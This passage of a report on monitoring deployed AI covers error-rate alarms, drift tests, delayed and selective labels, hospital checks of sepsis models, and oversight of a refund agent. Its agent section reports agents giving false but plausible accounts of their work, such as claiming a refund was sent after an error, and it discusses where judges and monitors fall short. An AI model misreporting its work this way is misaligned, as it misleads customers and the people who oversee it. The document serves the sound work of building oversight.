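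The method limits the chance of any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. By contrast, the agency's threshold of six has an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm each year. But most of the experiments set the limit at 25 percent, which is high. The guarantee also holds only if the human-reviewed cases are a random sample of current decisions. Appeals would not qualify, because claimants choose whether to appeal.

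A more practical drawback is that the alarm tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. If the agency's model ran at 1 percent for two years and then jumped to 2 percent, the average would take six months to reach 1.2 percent. An agency could restart the average at every software update, but would then have to decide how to divide the permitted false alarms between the restarts.

### Input drift and harm

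Many organisations monitor a model's inputs instead of its errors, because inputs are available immediately and without review. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of change. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the correct answers does not. In label shift, the mix of correct answers changes, as when flu becomes more common in winter. In concept drift, the same input calls for a different answer than before.

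A common drift test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares two sets of numbers, such as the past earnings of people who claimed last month and of people who claimed this month. For every earnings level, it calculates the share of claimants below that level in each month, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. With 10,000 claims in each month, a gap of about two percentage points is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the share of claimants who earned less than $5,000 rose from 30 to 32 percent, the test would raise an alarm. With this many claims, the test will detect many changes that harm nobody.

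Suppose a factory closes and its workers all file claims. The inputs change a lot, but if the model is as accurate on these claims as on others, the wrongful-denial rate stays at 1 percent. Now suppose the legislature extends benefits to people who leave work to care for a relative. The claims look the same as last month's, so the drift test detects no change, even though the model wrongly denies every newly eligible carer.

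Even when drift and harm occur together, the size of the drift does not reliably indicate how serious the harm is. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, explain that a fault can erase a whole group of data columns with little effect, while a short delay in updating another column can do serious damage. They also use data from a music streaming service, where a model predicts which users will cancel, to show that the same drift can have different causes. If users listen less, more of them will probably cancel. But if a database fault records active users as inactive, the model receives similar inputs even though the users are no more likely to cancel.

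The researchers tested two methods that estimate a model's performance without new correct answers. One assumes that the population has changed and the other that the recording has changed. The figures below are the average errors in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1:

| What actually happened | Assume no change | Assume the population changed | Assume the recording changed |
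|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A database fault hid their activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true. When the assumption was false, or when both kinds of change happened at once, the user would have been better off assuming that nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both kinds of change in older data with known answers. This generally improved the estimates, but the organisation needs records of what went wrong in its data systems.

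Other recent methods are designed to ignore harmless drift altogether. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes one that gives statistical guarantees, but only under certain assumptions. Zhang and colleagues point out that such methods usually need many cases and rest on assumptions that are hard to check. The method of this type that they tested on an image task raised no alarm during the experiment. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise for gradual changes. Its method estimates accuracy without correct answers, but obtains some when the estimate becomes too uncertain.

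*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, lists 45 works on detecting falling performance but only eight on monitoring with few or no correct answers. For now, a drift alarm is most useful as a reason to review extra cases, and regular reviews are still needed when there is no alarm.

### Correct answers that arrive late

The worked example assumed that staff could establish the right answer within the month. In other fields, organisations have to wait longer. Leest and colleagues mention fraud that is discovered only when a customer later reports it, and loan defaults that happen months after the lending decision. If the agency relied on appeals that took three months but were otherwise as informative as 200 reviews, its average detection delay would grow from nearly five months to nearly eight. It would wrongly deny about 300 more people during the extra three months.

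Outcomes that arrive late can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose judges eventually reverse 20 of each month's denials, half of them within three months. By June, they will have reversed only ten of March's denials. A manager who compares this with the 20 reversals for the previous March may conclude that the model has improved. A fair comparison would use the number of the previous March's denials that had been reversed after three months, which was also ten.

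### Answers that exist for only some decisions

Back-testing a bank's model leaves out the applicants the bank refused. Researchers call this gap the problem of selective labels. It also arises in bail decisions, where judges learn only whether the people they release reoffend, and in medicine, where doctors confirm a disease only in patients they test.

A monitor that tracks a lender's default rate can completely miss harm to people the lender refuses. For example, a lender's model accepts 600 applicants, of whom 30 default, a rate of 5 percent. After an update, it refuses another 100 people, 95 of whom would have repaid. It now accepts 500, of whom 25 default. The default rate is still 5 percent, so the monitor does not detect the harm to those 95 people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research which found that testing credit models only on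 approved applicants systematically misrepresents the models' accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

Retraining the model on the observed outcomes can entrench the problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple case in which a lender's model accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom have good outcomes. Since the lender never sees outcomes for anyone else, each retraining pushes the model towards the most extreme setting available.

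The best remedy depends on whether the missing answer exists. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes answers that are hidden from those that exist only if the organisation approves the case. An unemployment claimant was either eligible or not on the day of the decision. Human review of a random sample of refused claims can establish which, as the federal audits of denials do, provided the evidence still exists and the reviewers judge it correctly. A refused loan has no repayment record for a reviewer to find.

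Reviewers of refused loans can therefore only estimate what would have happened had the loans been granted. The closest recent example comes from medicine, where stopping treatment can make it impossible to know whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates a model against real outcomes where they are certain and against experts' estimates elsewhere. These estimates are imperfect, and the evaluation will not detect any biases the experts share with the model.

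A lender could also estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like similar accepted ones, a method credit analysts call reject inference. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) reports that when researchers tested the method's main assumption, it held only under narrow conditions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states that an exact answer requires two conditions. Among applicants with the same recorded data, acceptance must be unrelated to whether they would repay, and applicants of every type must have some chance of acceptance. A model that refuses everyone below a fixed score does not meet the second condition.

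Researchers can sometimes compare strict human officials with lenient ones who handle similar cases, to learn what happens to people the strict ones would refuse. They can't make this comparison when a single model replaces all the officials. The lender could get similar evidence by accepting a small random share of the applicants its model would refuse. This would produce repayment data within a year or two, but the lender would bear the extra defaults, and some borrowers would have debts they could not pay.

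*Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* describes a rare case where decisions to refuse are easy to check. A trading program that declines to buy an asset can still record its price afterwards. However, that price may differ from what it would have been if the program had bought the asset.

### Decisions that change the result

Some predictions trigger an action that makes them less accurate. Suppose an employment agency's model identifies 1,000 people as likely to be unemployed in a year, and 600 of them would be if they got no help. The agency coaches all 1,000, which gets 200 of the 600 into jobs. Only 400 are unemployed after a year, so the model's apparent accuracy for this group falls from 60 to 40 percent, even though both the model and the coaching worked. Hospitals have the same problem when treatment prevents the illness that the software predicted.

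A model can also look accurate partly because it caused the result it predicted. For example, if a lender charges a higher interest rate to people its model rates as risky, some may default because of the extra cost.

The most direct remedy is a hold-out group, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes as people who receive standard treatment whatever the model predicts. Their outcomes show how accurate the predictions are without the intervention, and comparing them with everyone else's shows whether the intervention helps. But the agency would be knowingly withholding help from people who may need it. This is easier to defend when there are too few places for everyone, because a lottery for the last places creates a comparison group without reducing the number of people helped.

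*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) offers a statistical test for whether predictions influence outcomes. Since this may change over time, the paper suggests setting aside a batch of cases for the test at regular intervals. This needs far fewer people than a permanent hold-out group, but the organisation must still be free to vary how it treats them.

### Harm to small groups

An overall error rate can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose that 200 of the agency's 10,000 monthly decisions concern seasonal farm workers, and that their wrongful-denial rate jumps from 1 to 10 percent. The overall rate rises only from 1 to 1.18 percent. If the agency reviews 1,000 random decisions a month and sets its alarm at 18 errors, it has about a 6 percent chance of detecting the increase in any given month.

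Analysing the farm workers separately within the same sample does not help much, because it contains only about 20 of them. Even if no errors are found among them in a month, their true error rate could plausibly be up to about 15 percent, by the rule of three. Roy and colleagues point out that a clean result from such an audit can mean that there is no disparity, that the audit examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small for the test to find anything.

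The agency could instead review 100 farm workers' cases a month. If five errors triggered an alarm, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.4 percent and the chance of detection 97 percent. But the agency cannot do this for every possible group, both because of the cost and because false alarms would become frequent. Twenty separate alarms, each with a 1.7 percent false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm in 28 percent of months. Stricter thresholds would solve that but slow detection, so the agency has to choose a few groups where it has reason to expect harm. It will probably learn of harm to the others from complaints, if at all.

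### Proxy measures that stop tracking harm

When full reviews are too expensive, agencies use proxies such as the number of successful appeals. Suppose that one in five wrongly denied claimants appeals and wins, so that 100 wrongful denials a month lead to 20 reversals. The agency then shortens its denial letter and moves the instructions for appealing to a website, and the share falls to one in ten. If wrongful denials double to 200 in the same month, the agency still sees 20 reversals, so neither a CUSUM nor any threshold applied to that count can detect the increase.

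Override rates are just as ambiguous. *Evaluation and Monitoring* explains that a high rate can mean that the model's recommendations are wrong or that the software presents good ones badly. A falling rate could mean that the model has improved or that staff have stopped checking. Dolin and colleagues warn that substitutes for the correct answer, such as billing codes used in place of a diagnosis, can also become less reliable over time.

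Proxies are especially unreliable when managers turn them into targets. Participants in NIST's workshops brought up Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. If the agency rewards its claims department for receiving few appeals, the department can improve its figures by making better decisions or by making it harder to appeal.

The agency can test a proxy by comparing it with a random sample of full reviews a few times a year. In the example above, the agency would probably have found about 20 wrongful denials in 1,000 reviews instead of the usual ten, while the number of successful appeals stayed flat. It would have learned that its model had become worse and that it could no longer rely on appeals to measure the decline.

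## Field studies of AI monitoring in hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on whether organisations check their AI systems against real results. The US government and the American Hospital Association (AHA) have run a national survey of hospitals' information technology since 2008, and in recent rounds they have asked what share of AI models staff have checked on the hospital's own data. Hospitals also record what happens to patients in more detail than most organisations do for their customers. If a model rates a patient as likely to return within a month, the records will often show whether the patient did.

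Hospitals have also long reviewed the quality of care separately from IT security. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) compare AI monitoring to the ongoing review of each clinician's practice and to quality control of imaging equipment. They argue that complaints and reports of serious events are unlikely to be enough on their own to monitor generative AI. Most of them work for Google, which develops medical AI, so they have an interest in how hospitals and regulators judge it.

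### What hospitals report

In 2024, 71 percent of US hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic health records, up from 66 percent in 2023, according to a government brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. Predictive AI here means models that classify people or give them a risk score, such as the chance that a patient will miss an appointment. The hospitals that used it reported these checks on their own data:

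| Check | 2023: any models | 2023: all or most models | 2024: any models | 2024: all or most models | 2024: don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Only about 3 percent of hospitals said they monitored none of their models, while 79 percent said they monitored at least a few and 18 percent did not know. The respondent was typically the chief information officer, who may not know about checks within individual departments.

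The survey had no question about how often hospitals monitor their models. A hospital that evaluated each model only once, a month after launch, could truthfully say that it had evaluated all of them. So at most 58 percent of these hospitals regularly monitor most of their models, provided their answers are accurate.

Hospitals rarely leave the evaluation of predictive AI to IT staff alone. When asked who was accountable for it, 66 percent named a dedicated committee or task force, 60 percent named department leaders and 41 percent named IT staff. These results are hard to compare with the business surveys, where information security was the most common owner of AI governance, because the hospital questionnaire did not offer a security department as an answer. Three-quarters of hospitals named more than one accountable group and a quarter named four. Sharing accountability brings in more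 skills but also makes it easier for each group to leave the job to the others.

Small and independent hospitals monitor their predictive AI less. Among hospitals that use it, 38 percent of independent ones monitored all or most of their models, compared with 62 percent of those in multi-hospital systems. The figures were 53 percent for hospitals with fewer than 100 beds and 65 percent for the largest. But only 37 percent of independent hospitals use predictive AI, compared with 86 percent of those in systems, which are better resourced. Because of this difference in use, the share of all hospitals that use predictive AI without reporting that they monitor most of it is lower among independent hospitals (about 23 percent) than among those in systems (about 33 percent).

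Money probably explains part of the gap. The market research firm Black Book surveyed 182 hospital leaders (summarised in Advisory Board, 2025). Small hospitals planned to spend a median of 2.3 percent of their 2026 IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance and safety, compared with 6.8 percent at large health systems.

Only 51 percent of hospitals responded to the survey in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to match all US hospitals on characteristics such as size and ownership, but this would not correct the results if hospitals with good monitoring were more willing to respond. Large chains may also give one answer for all their hospitals. In each year, the same share of for-profit hospitals reported checking most models for accuracy as for bias (85 percent, then 83 percent), which would be a surprising coincidence if each hospital had described its own practice.

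### Two readings of the 2023 survey

Paige Nong and colleagues also studied the 2023 data, in a paper published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. They found that 61 percent of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44 percent had tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. Chang and colleagues' overall figures for the same year are higher, at 80 percent for accuracy and 73 percent for bias.

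Both studies used answers from 2,425 hospitals to the same survey, so the difference must come from how they counted. Nong's team probably counted only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models, because Chang and colleagues' figures on that basis are 63 and 44 percent. On a consistent basis, bias testing rose from 44 to 57 percent in a year, which is a large increase. Comparing Nong's 44 percent with the 74 percent in the 2024 data would overstate that increase.

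Nong's team also found that hospitals were more likely to test models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or had built the models themselves. Testing was most common at hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks and less common where models handled outpatient follow-up or billing. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, the researchers suggested that some hospitals skip the tests because of cost, a lack of technical skill or a belief that testing isn't required.

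The 2024 survey also shows that some hospitals adopted generative AI before they had solid checks on their older models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) included hospitals whose predictive models ran outside the health record. A third of this wider group did none of the three checks for most of their models, and 28 percent of those hospitals already used generative AI.

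Use has since grown quickly. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 77 percent of hospitals used generative AI by 2025. That figure includes tools outside the health record, so it is better to compare 2024 with 2025 using only tools inside the record. Use of those rose from 32 to 61 percent. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) also asked hospitals whether they monitored generative AI after introducing it, but Richwine and colleagues report only adoption and use. The American Hospital Association (2026) repeats the monitoring questions in this year's survey and adds AI agents to the list of tools.

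### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 percent increase in deaths. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, released a model that gives patients a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

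*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened to patients at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. It covered 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic's documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team found 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

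The model flagged about 840 of the 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis (33 percent) and about 6,100 of the 35,900 without it (17 percent). As a result, only 12 percent of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

Epic's figures were higher partly because of how it defined the start of sepsis. The company used the time when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. The first model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who prescribed them for suspected sepsis could raise the patient's score. A hospital that monitored the model using Epic's definition might have overestimated its accuracy for years.

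Results elsewhere varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of Epic's first sepsis model and found an average AUC of 0.65. Almost all the variation between sites reflected real differences rather than chance. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. TechTarget reported Epic's response that most of the studies in the review concerned its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model adapts to each site.

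### The updated model at four health systems

Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four health systems with nine hospitals between them. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases:

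| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians' first orders, for correct alerts | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded because the model had no usable score yet | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

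The new version performed better than the old version at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and 7 to 14 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

But a hospital could not safely copy another's settings. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, so MetroHealth's threshold of 35 would have caught fewer. The AUC is also a poor guide to how useful the alerts are. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon. Sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth, with 18 cases per 1,000 visits against 64 in Oregon, so for each real case, more patients without sepsis could set off false alarms.

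The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so staff would also receive far more alerts than there are flagged patients. They would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not improve accuracy.

The 60 percent catch rate makes the model look more useful to a hospital than it would be, because it leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before they had a usable score. The model could not help these patients, who made up 30 percent of those with sepsis at Michigan. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available.

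The researchers treated a clinician's first order for antibiotics, a lactate blood test or a culture as a sign that someone already suspected sepsis. When they tested how well the model predicted sepsis before any of these orders, its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. This suggests that the model often gave staff information they had not yet acted on. However, the study did not measure how clinicians responded to the alerts or whether fewer patients died. The sepsis count also depends partly on clinicians, because it includes only patients who received cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompted a doctor to order both, the patient became more likely to count as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch, which makes a large effect like this less likely.

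### How hospital programmes work

The four health systems also kept the first version of the model running after they replaced it. Each system tuned the second version on its own past patients, then used it instead of the first to trigger alerts. The first version still calculated scores, which staff did not see, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. A benefits agency could do the same after a software update by having the old model score new claims for a few months without acting on the scores. Reviewers would then concentrate on the claims where the two versions disagreed, and check a random sample of the rest to find errors that both versions make.

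*AI Monitoring*, by the US non-profit Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital, so that staff could help them early. The model's AUC was above the usual standard. The oversight committee then asked how often the patients it flagged as high-risk returned, and learned that most did not, which the organisation's data scientists had missed. A care team that gets ten alerts in a week and sees only one or two of those patients return will soon ignore the alerts. IHI does not say whether the organisation changed the threshold, retrained the model or switched it off.

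IHI recommends measuring whether patients benefit and whether clinicians use the tool, as well as its accuracy. Some organisations make three people jointly responsible for each model: a clinician who knows the patients, a data scientist who can interpret the statistics and an IT specialist who runs the software. High-risk models get more frequent reviews. IHI also advises hospitals to set the review schedule, the required measures and the thresholds that trigger a formal decision on whether to keep the tool. But it says most health systems lack the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring and rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. This is hard to reconcile with the 79 percent of hospitals that reported monitoring in 2024, unless many of them were counting fairly limited checks.

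UC Davis Health in California uses a model to estimate each patient's risk of an unplanned hospital stay or emergency visit over the next 12 months, which helps staff choose who might benefit from a care manager. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how a team compared these predictions with actual outcomes across ethnic groups, genders and neighbourhoods. The team used patient data up to October 2021 and had to follow the patients until October 2022. During that year, successful care could have prevented some of the predicted visits and made those forecasts look wrong. If the model had underestimated one group's needs, those patients could have missed out on help for a year before the comparison was complete.

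Stanford's hospital used a faster method to check a model that identifies patients for advance care planning, in which staff and patients discuss future treatment. The published audit, *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models for advance care planning* (2022), compared the model's flags with clinicians' assessments of 225 patients. The clinicians judged that 99 patients met the criterion. The model flagged 85, and the clinicians agreed with 80 percent of those flags. They agreed with only 29 percent of the flags for Hispanic or Latino patients whose recorded race was "Other", which would justify a closer look. Many other subgroups were too small for the auditors to draw conclusions.

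### A year or more after launch

There is little published evidence on what happens to hospital AI tools after their first year. In July 2026, about 50 people, including health system executives, met in Los Angeles to discuss innovation. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that they broadly agreed that hospitals now review new tools well but are much less clear about who checks them 18 months later. These are the impressions of a small and probably well-informed group rather than measurements.

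Participants gave examples of how monitoring can lapse. One leader's health system had introduced software that moves urgent scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The software worked, but it was approved on a business case that left out the cost of the physician training and new compliance structures it required. The committee for new tools also never sees the AI features added in updates to personnel or finance software. Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, expected hospitals to choose vendors partly on how well the vendors monitor their own products, since no health system can monitor everything itself.

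The performance of AI tools does not always decline after deployment. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites a COVID-19 diagnosis model whose AUC stayed around 0.70, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74, over its first 19 weeks in use. That is fairly stable, though 19 weeks is a short period. The sepsis study includes nearly 18 months of data from Oregon, but its main results give one figure per health system for the whole period, so a slow decline might not show in the average.

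Hospitals can also keep using a tool long after researchers have published evidence against it, as happened with the first sepsis model. By Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second for live predictions. This was four years after the Michigan study and almost three years after the second version came out. Some of the organisations still using the first version may have tested it and found that it worked for their patients, but the survey data make it unlikely that all of them had.

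### Shared registries

A small hospital may have too few patients to evaluate a model on its own data. Suppose it sees 90 cases of sepsis a year and its model catches 54 of them, or 60 percent. The true rate could plausibly be from about 50 to 70 percent, so the hospital would struggle to notice a moderate decline even after a year.

The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, has proposed that hospitals share their monitoring results through a registry. Eleven founding health systems, including the Cleveland Clinic, Kaiser Permanente and Stanford Medicine, would report how models performed on their own patients. When Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* described the plan in 2025, the coalition was still building the registry and choosing common measures. The Food and Drug Administration authorises many medical AI products but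 lacks the capacity to assess how they perform once hospitals use them, according to the article.

A registry like this could have revealed the first sepsis model's problems sooner, because a hospital that finds a low AUC might blame its own data until it sees similar results from several other hospitals. A small hospital still couldn't use the registry to choose an alert threshold, because the right threshold varied so much across four health systems. Hospitals that volunteer their results may also be the ones that monitor best. The coalition's planned "stamp of approval" would certify that a vendor had correctly filled in a form about its model, which is little evidence of how well the model works.

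### Where nobody records the outcome

Hospitals, like some other organisations, now use AI whose mistakes they may never discover. Their most common AI tool in 2025, used by 73 percent of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Blood tests can help show whether a sepsis alert was right, but no later event reliably reveals that a note left out an allergy. IHI says best practices for generative AI are still developing and suggests structured review by clinicians, who would have to compare the note with what the patient and doctor said.

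Much of what hospitals have learned would help other organisations too. A bank can measure how often its fraud flags are right instead of relying on an overall accuracy score. An insurer can keep running an old model alongside its replacement without using the old model's output. Any organisation that uses AI can make a data scientist and an expert in the work jointly responsible for monitoring it.

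Comparing predictions with later events is harder to copy outside hospitals. Hospitals collect most of the necessary data while treating patients, but an employer that screens job applicants never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job. It could follow Stanford's example and ask experienced recruiters to assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the model's scores. This would reveal many obvious errors, but not a prejudice that the recruiters share with the model, such as one against people with career gaps.

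## How companies watch language models and AI agents in use

Before a company can count the errors of a language model or an AI agent, it has to decide what an error is and, for an agent, find out what the agent did. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with one later event, but a language model that deals with customers produces text, and an agent also changes records and moves money.

For example, an online shop might run a refund agent on a model from an outside developer, which makes the shop the deployer. A customer writes that a $180 coffee machine arrived with a cracked tank and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, reads the shop's refund policy, requests a $180 refund through the payment company's software, marks the order as refunded and tells the customer to expect the money within five days.

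### Why an agent is harder to watch than a risk score

The agent could reasonably have offered a replacement, or asked for a photo of the crack first. Two experienced managers might disagree about which was best, so the shop has no single correct answer to grade replies against. An agent given exactly the same task twice may also produce different results, according to earlier NIST work cited by Rao and colleagues. Passing a test before launch is therefore limited evidence about what the agent will do for the next customer.

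Errors can also build up over the steps of a task. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it will get all five steps of the refund right 95 percent of the time (0.99^5). For a task of 50 steps, the figure is 61 percent. The true figure will be higher if the agent corrects some of its mistakes, and lower if it makes more of them as a long task goes on. A long task also takes much more reading to check.

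Most of the information about the refund's results is in other organisations' systems. The shop has to ask the payment company whether it sent the money and the bank whether the money arrived.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that most agents get no quick signal of whether their work is correct. Programming is an exception, because code either runs or fails and automatic tests can check it within minutes. One team interviewed for the paper had built an agent for insurance approvals, and feedback came only through delayed consequences such as financial losses or patients waiting for approval.

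### The activity record

To investigate a problem, the shop needs a record of the customer's message, the agent's instructions, the model version, every tool call (a request from the agent to another program) and every result. If the customer complains, staff can then see whether the agent misread the policy or the order system gave it the wrong price. A participant in NIST's workshops asked whether there was some way to "backtrack" after harm, which usually isn't possible without such a record.

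The record of an agent's work ends when the agent finishes its task, so it doesn't include later failures. For example, a payment company might accept a refund request, and the bank might reject the transfer two days later because the customer's account is closed. The record would still show a successful tool call and a message to the customer, even though the customer has not received the refund.

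### State checks

A state check could find the missing refund. It is an ordinary program that inspects the systems the agent was supposed to change and ignores what the agent wrote. A week after each refund, it could look up whether the payment company sent the money, $180 in this case, and compare the result with the order record.

State checks also help catch what *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) calls "fail-plausible" failures, in which a system turns an error into output that is coherent and fits the context but is false. In one incident behind the paper, an agent system captured error pages and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" based on them. Similarly, a refund agent could get an error message from the payment company and tell the customer that the money was on its way. The agent's reply would look normal, but a state check would show that the payment company had no refund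 on file.

This works only if someone can specify in advance what the systems should contain. For example, the agent might refuse the refund because the customer wrote after 30 days, even though the machine has a two-year guarantee. After a refusal, the program checks that no payment was made and that the order is unchanged. Both are true here, so the wrongful refusal passes the check.

### Automated judges

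An automated judge could catch that refusal by comparing the conversation with the shop's policy. Of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, every one that used an automated judge combined it with human review. The judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without the random sample, nobody would see the judge's high-confidence mistakes.

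A judge is limited by the evidence it gets. If the shop introduced the two-year guarantee last month but forgot to update its policy document, the agent and the judge will both work from the old text, and the judge will approve every refusal.

Judges also have faults. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines 22 silent failures in a single agent system, whose operators had added a daily AI "observer" to criticise the previous day's outputs. The observer found real problems, including a fabrication, as well as two bugs in itself. It also wrongly reported that an output had been cut off, because of a flaw in how it sampled text. The study recommends governing and testing a judge as strictly as the system it judges, including by deliberately introducing faults to see whether the judge notices them.

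The follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes a more careful design in which a filter with fixed rules runs before the judge, the judge must base its findings on evidence, and neither can change anything in the system. The last restriction is sensible for the shop too, because a judge that could reverse refunds would itself need monitoring.

### Sampled review and complaints

An employee who knows about the new guarantee would recognise the wrongful refusal immediately, but only if they saw the case. Suppose the agent handles 20,000 conversations a month and staff review a random 200. If a fault affects only the 20 customers who bought through a partner's website, the sample has an 18 percent chance of including at least one of them.

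People can also look for problems by using the product themselves. The system in *When Errors Become Narratives* had 4,286 automated tests and 827 governance checks, which were passing during most of the incidents, partly because the study collected failures that tests had missed. Still, the most productive way to find failures was to have a person look at the product as a user would. The shop could do this cheaply by having an employee order a coffee machine, return it and wait for the refund.

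Some of the 20 customers will complain, which can reveal a fault too rare to appear in the sample. Others will only repeat their question or tell the agent that it has misunderstood. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find such failures from users' responses. The aim is to discover kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for. Staff corrections can also reveal failures, for example when a supervisor overturns a refusal.

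All these signals depend on somebody realising that something is wrong. If the agent offers $90 in store credit, a customer who doesn't know they are owed the full $180 may accept, thank the agent and give it five stars.

### Escalation and stopping

When a check finds a problem, somebody has to act on it. The shop could send all refunds above $500 to staff, pause the agent automatically when the judge flags too many refusals in an hour, or let a supervisor switch it off. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to act and the control to do it. They warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. A supervisor would be in that position if they saw refusals double but had to wait for a vendor to change the settings.

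They also distinguish real-time oversight, such as correcting one output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks and leads to a redesign or retraining. The shop needs both, because a supervisor who overturns one refusal helps only that customer while the outdated policy document continues to affect the others.

OpenAI reported pausing access to a model in July 2026. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff had limited access to the model, which was trained for long-running tasks, and it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole task runs before restoring limited access.

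Switching off the refund agent would not help the customers it has already refused. The shop can find them only if it has kept a record of the agent's activity and can describe the fault precisely enough to search the record for it.

### What companies reported doing in 2025

Pan and colleagues' study is unusual because its data come directly from people who build agents. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and six with pilots. They also received 306 valid responses to an online survey and based their main results on the 86 that concerned agents in production or in pilots.

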